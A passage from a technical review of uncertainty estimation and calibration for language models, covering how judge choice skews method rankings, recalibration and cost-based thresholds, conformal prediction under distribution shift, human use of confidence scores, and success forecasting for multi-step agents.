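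Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of judging correctness. When correctness was judged with a word-overlap or embedding measure, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with actual uncertainty methods. With an LLM as judge, the two length counts came last. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed sharply depending on how correctness was judged.

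Four people labelled each of 450 answers to show which judges to trust. LLM judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, agreed with them best. Many of the other measures depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as right, and the best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the model was. However, if the same LLM judges the answers and produces the uncertainty score, its judging errors may be related to that score. This is a concern for Xia and colleagues' results, since their model judged its own answers.

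### Better scores lose more from bad labels

Many published comparisons may have this problem. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from a large archive of language-processing research. Of these, 61 used an automatic judge, and only 14 of the 61 checked it against human labels. LLM judges were the most common, but 19 papers used word overlap and 14 used exact or approximate matching.

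The researchers then had people label the answers that four small Llama and Qwen models gave to TriviaQA questions and to ambiguous and unambiguous AmbigQA questions. They ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, first using the human labels and then using labels from a range of automatic judges. They grouped the judges by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 of how well a judge identifies right answers.

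On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence ranked first with human labels, at 0.92. With good judges (F1 above 0.7), it lost 0.11 on average and its average rank fell to 2.3. With middling judges, it lost 0.22 and its average rank fell to 4.3. With Qwen2.5-7B, bad judges (F1 below 0.3) almost inverted the ranking. The method that ranked first with human labels, which measures how often samples avoid contradicting the answer, fell to an average rank of 6.3 out of seven. Predictive entropy, which ranked last with human labels at 0.67, gained 0.29 and had an average rank of 1.3.

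Two effects explain part of this pattern. By the formula above, even random label errors lower a high AUROC more than one near 0.5. Choosing the best of seven scores on about 100 answers also favours one that did well partly by chance with those labels, so we should expect its AUROC to fall somewhat with any other labels. Neither effect can explain why the AUROC of predictive entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.96 when bad judges labelled the answers, so those judges' mistakes must have been related to the score.

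A judge's F1 only roughly predicted whether it would reproduce the human ranking of the methods. Judges with nearly the same F1 produced rankings of quite different quality, because the ranking depends on which answers a judge misjudges. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a judge within the comparison, using the scores and metric the user plans to report.

### LM-Polygraph and UQLM

Two open-source Python packages save users most of the programming. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes a framework that collects many uncertainty methods and includes a benchmark that users can extend. The framework builds on Hugging Face's software for running open models, so it suits organizations that host their own. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) later used it for a comparative study, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Santilli and colleagues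 think length bias may have inflated sequence probability's ranking in the original 2023 results, so the package's collection of methods is a better reason to use it than those rankings.

UQLM calls models through the LangChain library, so it also works with commercial models. Bouchard and colleagues, who developed it at CVS Health, divide its scores into four groups: agreement among sampled answers, token probabilities, verdicts from LLM judges, and weighted combinations of these.

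UQLM can also tune the weights it uses to combine scores. The user supplies questions with ideal answers, UQLM grades the model's responses against them, and an optimizer finds the weights that maximize AUROC or another target. Unless the user provides a grading function, UQLM has the model that wrote the responses grade them. If that model also produces one of the combined scores, as in the package's example, the tuning may reward it for agreeing with its own mistakes. Supplying hand-checked grades avoids this.

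### Testing the methods on one's own questions

Since the winner depends on the task, the model and the labels, an organization learns more from a modest test on its own questions than from any published ranking. The test needs enough wrong answers, not just enough questions. A standard approximation gives these 95% margins for a score with an AUROC of 0.80:

| Answers tested | Wrong answers | Margin |
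|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | ±0.12 |
| 500 | 100 | ±0.05 |
| 2,000 | 400 | ±0.03 |
| 500 | 25 | ±0.11 |

A test of a hundred answers is enough to show that a score is useless, but not to show which of two decent scores is better. The last row shows that a more accurate model needs a larger test. One workable procedure follows.

1. Draw about 500 questions at random from real use, and more if the model is rarely wrong. Keep the proportions of easy, hard and ambiguous questions as they are. Set aside a further 200 or so for choosing prompts, sample sizes and weights, so that the test questions play no part in those choices.

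2. Generate the answers with the model version, prompt and decoding settings that the finished system will use. Compute every score for the same answers.

3. Have people label the answers without seeing the scores. A second person should label at least 100 of them. If the two often disagree, the definition of a right answer needs work before any method can be tested.

4. If hand-labelling everything costs too much, use an LLM judge from a different model family for the rest. On the hand-labelled part, compute each score's AUROC twice, with the human labels and with the judge's. A judge that changes the order of the leading methods is unsuitable, even if it agrees with people on most answers.

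5. Include baselines that cost almost nothing: the length of the answer, perplexity where the provider returns token probabilities, and stated confidence where it doesn't. If length does well with the judge's labels but poorly with the human ones, the labels are biased.

6. Estimate the uncertainty of each difference by bootstrapping. The program draws 500 answers from the 500 at random, allowing repeats, and computes the difference in AUROC between two scores. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. This is better than comparing two separate margins, because both scores face the same hard questions in every round.

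7. Repeat the comparison for each important type of question, since an overall lead can come from one type alone. These intervals will be wider.

Suppose perplexity scores 0.74 in such a test and semantic entropy scores 0.77, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.07. The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the extra samples help. If a gain of 0.03 would justify the extra computation, the organization can label more answers and test again. Otherwise, it can keep perplexity.

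## From a calibrated score to a reliable system

An organization can test uncertainty scores on its own questions to find which one ranks answers best, but it must still decide which answers to release. To do that, it has to turn the score into a probability, set a threshold based on the consequences of releasing a wrong answer or withholding a correct one, and count the errors among the answers it releases.

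### Recalibration, threshold and error count

Recalibration needs labelled answers, split at random into one set for fitting and another for checking. A program uses the first set to fit a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. Common choices are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve; temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number that makes all the confidences more or less extreme; and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern but needs more data.

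*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on a neural network that forecasts rain. Platt scaling reduced the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.038, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.008. Accuracy hardly changed, at just under 80%. The dataset covered about 145,000 days, so isotonic regression may not do as well with a few hundred labelled answers.

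The threshold follows from the costs. If a released error costs $L$ and referring an answer to a reviewer costs $R$, an answer with confidence $c$ has an expected error cost of $(1-c)L$. Releasing it pays when

$$(1-c)L<R,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>1-\frac{R}{L}$$

With $L=10$ and $R=1$, as in the earlier example of 100 questions, the threshold is 0.9. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses a share $m$ of them, referral prevents less loss and the threshold falls to $1-R/((1-m)L)$. For a reviewer who misses 20% of errors, it is 0.875.

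The remaining errors have to be counted on the checking set, because the error rate would look too low on the data used to fit the curve. If the system releases 600 answers from the checking set and 30 are wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 7%. If it releases 60 and three are wrong, the interval is about 2% to 14%. The wider interval includes the break-even error rate of 10%, so the smaller test isn't enough to establish that the system is worth using.

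Zong and colleagues describe a stricter way to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, a program computes an upper limit on the error rate of the answers that threshold would release, and it accepts only thresholds whose limit is below a target. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the program requires a higher confidence level for each limit when it tries more of them.

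### Two calibrated scores for 1,000 questions

Suppose the costs are still 10 and 1, and a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One score gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Another gives 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.325 to the other 400, of which 130 are right. Both scores are perfectly calibrated because each confidence equals the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

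| | 0.7 for every answer | 0.95 or 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Answers referred | 1,000 | 400 |
| Wrong answers released | 0 | 30 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 700 |

With the constant score, the system again sends every answer to review. With the two-level score, it releases 600 answers and refers the other 400. The 30 errors among the released answers cost 300 and the referrals cost 400, for a total of 700. A score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers would reduce the total to 300.

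How much the better ranking saves depends on the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Total cost, constant score | Total cost, two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 600 | 460 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the penalty for an error is 50, even the better group of answers isn't accurate enough to release, so the two-level score provides no benefit. A score can therefore help with routine questions but not with high-stakes ones, even when the model and AUROC are the same.

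Calibration matters too. Suppose the raw version of the two-level score gave 0.99 and 0.92 instead of 0.95 and 0.325. Both are above 0.9, so the system would release all 1,000 answers, including 300 wrong ones, for a total penalty of 3,000. Recalibration would reduce that to 700. With an overconfident constant score of 0.95, recalibration would reduce the penalty only from 3,000 to 1,000.

Recalibrating with a single rising curve can't close the remaining gap of 300, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, though isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which may shift the AUROC slightly. Fitting a separate curve for each type of question can change the order. If the 600 and the 400 answers came from two subjects, separate curves would turn the constant 0.7 into the two-level score by adding information about the subject.

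An organization with a fixed number of reviewers may not need recalibration. If the reviewers can check 400 answers, the system sends them the 400 with the lowest confidence. Only the order of the scores matters here, so even the raw scores of 0.99 and 0.92 select the right group.

### Calibration and ranking in 80 models

Real models can also have one of the two properties without the other. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if it was uncertain. They took three scores from each reply: the inverse of its perplexity, the stated confidence, and a rating of the hedging. A Llama 4 model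 produced the rating by estimating how certain the reply sounded with the confidence number removed.

Across the models, calibration error and AUROC had little correlation, and for the hedging score almost none. Four models illustrate this for the hedging score:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.880 | 0.015 | 0.762 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.064 | 0.601 |
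| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.166 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.635 | 0.252 | 0.781 |

Phi-4-reasoning has a quarter of GPT-4.1-nano's calibration error but is much worse at ranking its answers. The low calibration error may largely reflect high accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. In all four rows, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 0.88 and 0.98, so the models may have expressed similar average confidence and differed mainly in how often they were right.

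Some of the figures call for caution because the researchers dropped an average of 17% of replies, from which their program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering, which is more likely on hard questions. Dropping those questions raises accuracy and makes a confident model look better calibrated. For Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, accuracy is 67% in the paper's text but 88% in its results table. Such exclusions may explain the difference.

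The hedging score also makes the smallest models look better at expressing uncertainty than they are. The Llama judge rated badly formatted replies as uncertain, and most of those replies were wrong. Qwen3-0.6B therefore had an AUROC of 0.763 for hedging but only 0.526 for its stated confidence.

On average across all 80 models, hedging did better than the other two scores on both measures. Sampling did better than hedging in a side test on Qwen3 models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement with ten extra answers had a calibration error of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.218 and 0.705 for hedging.

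In Tao and colleagues' full results, token probabilities had a higher calibration error with post-training than without it in all six pairs of Qwen3 models. This contradicts their statement that post-training improved calibration for all three scores, but matches OpenAI's earlier finding for GPT-4.

### Putting the costs in the prompt

A developer can tell the model the penalty for errors and let it decide whether to answer, instead of having a program apply the threshold. Zong and colleagues did this with I-CALM, a prompt that gave GPT-5 mini payoffs and principles and also had it state its confidence. When the model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, so they could count how many wrong and how many right answers it had withheld.

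The table compares I-CALM with a plain threshold on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of PopQA questions.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers, plain threshold | Wrong answers, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |

I-CALM clearly helped Llama, made little difference to Gemini and did slightly worse than the plain threshold on GPT-5 mini. The researchers report an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, which they define as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That average combines gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, so it is of little use for predicting the effect on a stronger model. Even with I-CALM, about a third of the answers that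 GPT-5 mini and Gemini gave were wrong.

With the payoffs removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. With the request for a confidence removed, it answered only 25%, and 26% of those answers were wrong, but it also withheld many answers that would have been right.

In a test of extreme payoffs, GPT-5 mini did not choose between answering and abstaining in the way that would maximize its score. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, 41.8% of its answers were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 to 100, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99.4%, yet 42.5% of the answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had far more effect, reducing the figure to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining earns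 more points than a correct answer, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

Developers should therefore tune an announced payoff by experiment. If they need a particular trade-off between errors and referrals, they should ask the model for a confidence score, recalibrate it, and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, describe the standard procedure, which is simplest for multiple-choice questions. For each of $m$ labelled questions, the program computes a number that is high when the right option looks implausible to the model, such as 1 minus the option's probability. It sorts these numbers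 and takes the one at position

$$k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user will accept. For a new question, the set contains every option whose number is at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest number. If that number is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. So when a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

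The guarantee relies on an argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, the number for its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the numbers are sorted together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument works for any model and any score, however badly calibrated, but it requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any labelled one would not change the probabilities.

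The guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so a system could cover 98% of easy questions and 66% of hard ones and still reach 90% if three-quarters of the questions are easy. A weak model can reach the target by listing most of the options. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets that contain a single answer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets have one option and 80 of those are wrong, while 20 of the larger sets miss the right option. Coverage is 90%, but a system that answers only when the set has one option is right 84% of the time.

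Free-text questions have no fixed list of options, so the program has to generate candidate answers first. The four conformal methods in Liu and colleagues' table all need several generations per question, and only one works with text-only access. Changing the threshold can't add the right answer if it was never among the candidates.

### When the questions or the settings change

A change in the questions can invalidate both the guarantee and an ordinary recalibration curve. If hard questions become more common in the two-level example, 400 answers might get a confidence of 0.95 and 600 get 0.325, with the same accuracy in each group as before. The two-level score would still be calibrated, and the total cost would rise only from 700 to 800. The constant score of 0.7 would no longer be calibrated, because overall accuracy would have fallen to 57.5%.

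A change in accuracy within the groups is worse. If users start asking about a new subject and only 85% of the 600 high-confidence answers are right, the system releases 90 errors. The total cost is then 1,300, which is more than referring everything would cost. To notice the change, the organization has to keep labelling some of the answers it releases. In a random sample of 200 released answers, a reviewer would expect to find about ten errors before the change and 30 after it.

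With a fixed threshold, the coverage of conformal prediction cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a Qwen2.5 model calibrated on GSM8K with a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a very different set of difficult science questions. But the bound can be very low, since with the same target, a distance of 0.3 would guarantee only 58% coverage.

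Coverage can fall far below its target on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five clinical prediction models for chronic kidney disease, none of them LLMs, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test data from the same source as the calibration data. On patients from a different dataset, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%.

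Coverage can fall even when the questions and the model's training stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small language models in 12 configurations, combining four temperatures with three levels of quantization (the numerical precision of the model's stored weights). On MMLU-Pro, with a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights but were calibrated in a different configuration, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the worst choice of calibration settings gave 50.8%.

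The earlier example of three candidate tokens shows how temperature can do this. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.12. If the tokens are answer options and the cut-off is 0.15, as above, the set contains two options at temperature 1 but only one at temperature 0.5. If the second option is right, lowering the temperature removes the right answer from the set.

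The effect varied between tasks. On a dataset of commands for mobile phones, coverage stayed within a few points of the target on average. Using the highest threshold from all 12 configurations restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same trade-off with image classifiers. Its method adjusts the threshold using unlabelled data from the new source, which recovers some of the lost coverage but produces larger sets.

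Researchers often don't test uncertainty methods on data that differs from the training data. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 methods that learn from labelled data, and only ten of the papers proposing them included such a test.

### Should every model report its calibration?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that developers should publish a calibration score next to every accuracy score. They found no calibration figures in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most benchmarks already supply the correctness labels, so adding a confidence for each answer would take little extra work. They also point out that researchers rely on confidence when they use LLMs as judges or to select training data, usually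 without checking it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's main example is a pair of models that are both right 90% of the time. They argue that if one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can tell its errors from its right answers. That benefit comes from ranking as much as from calibration, since a constant confidence of 0.9 would also be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate errors from right answers. They acknowledge that constant scores can be perfectly calibrated, yet they call AUROC less useful for deployment. The 1,000-question example and the MMLU-Pro results both suggest that developers should report calibration and AUROC together.

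Devic and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the field keeps improving results on metrics such as ECE and the Brier score without testing whether people make better decisions as a result. They reviewed 40 papers that propose uncertainty methods for LLMs, most of them motivated by helping users know when to trust an answer. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used, 15 are multiple-choice. Only two have a real application, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard, and none involves high stakes. In one collection of real chatbot conversations, only 6.3% of the queries were factual questions.

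They answer two likely objections. The first is that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork for later human studies. They reply that research on explaining AI decisions took that path, and researchers then found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. The second is that human studies are too slow and expensive. They reply that a poor system can cost more, and give the example of a commercial sepsis detection tool that performed badly in hospitals and lost clinicians' trust.

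The critique covers scores that people read. Devic and colleagues exclude autonomous agents and accept that the usual metrics may already be useful for selective answering. When a program applies the threshold, a developer can calculate the benefit from labelled answers and costs, as in the example above. That calculation doesn't account for how people react to a score when they make the decision themselves.

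### What people do with a confidence score

Studies of human decisions give little support to the idea that better calibration is enough. Nizri and colleagues showed rain forecasts to 150 people, who rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment used loan applications. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the predictions, but adding a correction for how people perceive probabilities did. People tend to underrate high probabilities and overrate low ones, treating a reported 90% as about 79%, so the corrected system reports a number higher than its calibrated estimate when the probability is high. Trust ratings did not differ between the methods. Agreement with a forecast does not guarantee a good decision, and a system that deliberately displays inaccurate probabilities misleads anyone who takes them literally.

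People can learn to correct a biased score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with unbiased confidence. With a reversed ranking, where high confidence meant a likely error, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

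This favours ranking over calibration, since people could compensate for inflated numbers but struggled when the order was reversed. But the conditions were unusually good. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, far better than the LLM scores in the comparisons above. People also found out straight away whether an answer was right, which chatbot users rarely do.

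*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on LLMs. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a stated uncertainty for the whole answer, a stated uncertainty for each reasoning step, or words shaded by token probability.

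| Uncertainty shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays produced a statistically significant change in accuracy, but the rise in agreement with shaded words was significant. People who saw uncertainties for each reasoning step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw none, so the display partly replaced independent checking.

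The study leaves open whether a good score would work. The researchers deliberately used the model's ordinary scores, which are often overconfident, and did not select answers by how informative the scores were. Each group gave 384 answers, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 7 points, and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Even a good score may need to account for what the user already knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez on users who have information the model lacks. Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right. A doctor who has examined the patients finds 50 of the diagnoses plausible, of which 48 are right, and doubts the other 50, of which 32 are right. The score is calibrated overall but too low for the plausible diagnoses (96% right) and too high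 for the doubtful ones (64%). Calibrating it separately for each level of the doctor's confidence would correct both errors.

Devic and colleagues recommend comparing three groups: people who see the model's answer and its score, people who see only the answer, and people who work without the model. An organization can run the same comparison before launch with its own staff and questions, recording the errors in their final decisions, the time they take and how often they check a source.

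## Long answers, reasoning and agents

Most of the tests described so far use a question, a short answer and a label that marks the answer right or wrong. Many systems now write reports, reason at length before answering, or work as agents that search, run software and send messages. In their 2026 survey of agents, Lin and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume one input, one output and one correctness label. But a report can be wrong in many places, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones.

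### Splitting a long answer into claims

A two-page report on a company can be right about its revenue and wrong about its founder, so a single uncertainty score for the whole report gives the reader little idea of what to check. Comparing whole reports doesn't solve this, because ten sampled reports will almost always differ in some detail, and semantic entropy would therefore be at its maximum for nearly every question.

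In claim-level scoring, a program, usually an LLM, rewrites the report as a list of short factual statements and scores each one. With text-only access, it can turn a claim into a question, ask the model that question several times and count how often the answers support the claim. It can also compare the claim with other sampled reports, much as SelfCheckGPT does with sentences. The reader can then check the weakest claims first, or the system can delete them. Lin and colleagues cite work by Mohri and Hashimoto that uses conformal prediction to remove unsupported claims. Deletion can make the remaining text more reliable, but it may remove the part the user asked for.

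Scores for individual claims are hard to combine into a score for a whole report. If a report makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the expected number of errors is one, whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance that the report has no errors is 36% if they are independent and 95% if they always occur together. Errors in a long text are unlikely to be independent. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that a model may write later sentences that support an early false claim, even when it can identify the claim as false in isolation. This is a good reason to ask the model about each claim separately from the text.

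Splitting also loses information:

- Qualifications can disappear. "The drug lowered blood pressure in rats" may become "The drug lowered blood pressure".
- Two true claims can have a false "because" between them.
- Omissions get no score, so a report that leaves out the drug's main side effect can look perfect.
- A wrong dose counts the same as a wrong publication year unless someone assigns weights to the claims.

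### Written reasoning helps agreement scores most

Ou and colleagues repeated their comparison with a prompt that made four small models reason step by step before answering. Averaged over models and methods, the ranking metrics improved by 4.5% on TriviaQA and 33% on the mathematics questions in GSM8K, but fell by 2.1% on programming problems. Part of the gain in mathematics comes from more accurate answers, because two of the three ranking metrics rise with the model's accuracy. The table shows the third metric, AUROC, which avoids this problem. It covers three of the models answering TriviaQA with reasoning, with the change from direct answers in brackets.

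| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.84 (+0.14) | 0.88 (+0.12) | 0.81 (0.00) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 (+0.11) | 0.86 (+0.11) | 0.78 (+0.01) |
| Sequence probability | 0.69 (+0.02) | 0.65 (−0.19) | 0.67 (+0.05) |
| Perplexity | 0.66 (−0.05) | 0.64 (−0.18) | 0.64 (+0.01) |
| P(True) | 0.63 (−0.01) | 0.70 (−0.16) | 0.54 (+0.01) |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.74 (+0.01) | 0.43 (−0.18) |

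On Qwen3-4B, token probabilities ranked direct answers better than sampling did, but with reasoning they did much worse and fell behind sampling. A likely cause is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 60% of the time and another 40%, and each leads to a different answer with a probability of 0.99. The final answer then looks almost certain in any single run, and the 60/40 split shows up only across repeated runs.

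Ou and colleagues' results give little support to their suggested explanation, that the reasoning itself supplies useful evidence, such as how stable the intermediate steps are and whether they fit the final answer. CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ are designed to use such evidence, but with the two Qwen models, none of the four versions of CoT-UQ had an AUROC above 0.57 on trivia or mathematics, and Topo-UQ ranged from 0.44 to 0.62. BSDetector, which relies partly on agreement between samples, reached 0.93 on mathematics with both models. It was far less reliable on programming problems, where its AUROC with Qwen3-4B fell from 0.76 for direct answers to 0.45 with reasoning.

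These small models were prompted to reason, so the results may not apply to large models trained to reason. The other evidence is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that the written reasoning of Magistral Small contained information about the model's confidence, while Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning could make confidence in the final answer less well calibrated. For now, repeated sampling is the best-supported uncertainty score for reasoned answers, but it takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long.

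A system that has generated several lines of reasoning can use confidence to choose between their answers. Suppose three runs give the answer 40 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give 42 with a confidence of 0.9 each. A majority vote gives 40, but adding up the confidences favors 42, by 1.8 to 1.5. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems act on uncertainty, explains that this method needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. It cites results in which scores that were well calibrated across all questions often separated them poorly. A high AUROC across questions is not enough either, because a score can reach it by being lower on harder questions.

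### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to book a trip and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten steps succeed in 60% of runs. If the failures always coincide, for example because the agent misread the date at the start, all ten succeed in 95% of runs. If no run contains more than one failure, each step fails in a different 5% of runs, so all ten succeed in only 50%. A confidence of 0.95 at every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so calibration at each step doesn't determine how often the whole task succeeds.

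For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes of dependence between steps with a two-step task decided by one flip of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never succeeds. Multiplying the steps' 50% success rates gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

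Multiplying the chances of success at each step works if each one is the chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. These conditional chances are hard to measure late in a long task because few runs get that far without an error. For example, if each step had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 77 of 1,000 runs would complete 50 steps without an error.

The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the task. If the agent in the example can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to about 98%. One way to allow for recovery is to model the agent as moving between a few states, as Tran-Truong and Le do in work that Lin and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes at the next step with a probability of 0.3, stays on track with 0.5 and gets stuck with 0.2. A stuck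 agent gets back on track with a probability of 0.25, stays stuck with 0.5 and fails for good with 0.25. If $r$ is the chance of eventual success from each state, then

$$r_{\text{track}}=0.3+0.5\,r_{\text{track}}+0.2\,r_{\text{stuck}},\qquad r_{\text{stuck}}=0.25\,r_{\text{track}}+0.5\,r_{\text{stuck}}$$

The solution is 0.75 for an agent on track and 0.375 for a stuck one. The model requires states that capture what matters for success and enough recorded runs to estimate the probabilities.

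In practice, step scores are also often too high, and multiplying them compounds the excess. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four scores. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

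Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which each action changes what the agent can do next. A step counted as correct if it did not lengthen an expert program's remaining plan. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors in the first 20 steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

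### Agents forecasting their own success

An alternative is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues found little earlier evidence on how well this works. They collected 120 papers on uncertainty in LLMs and agents, and two people classified each one independently. The most common combination, found in 18 papers, was sampling with systems that retrieve documents. None of the 120 provided a shared set of agent runs from several fields for comparing forecasts of success, so Lin and colleagues ran their own tests.

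They propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It treats each step as a checkpoint and compares the forecast made there with the run's final outcome, which is the only label it needs. It pools the forecasts from all checkpoints and is otherwise calculated like ordinary ECE. Because of the pooling, errors at different stages can cancel out. If an agent always forecasts 60%, and 80% of its early checkpoints but only 40% of an equal number of late ones belong to runs that eventually succeed, the TC-ECE is zero. The researchers therefore also report the gap between forecast and success rate at each step.

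The researchers tested four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, in at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played ALFWorld games of at most 50 steps each. They compared each forecast with a baseline that estimated success from the step number alone.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, agent's forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step number |
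|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

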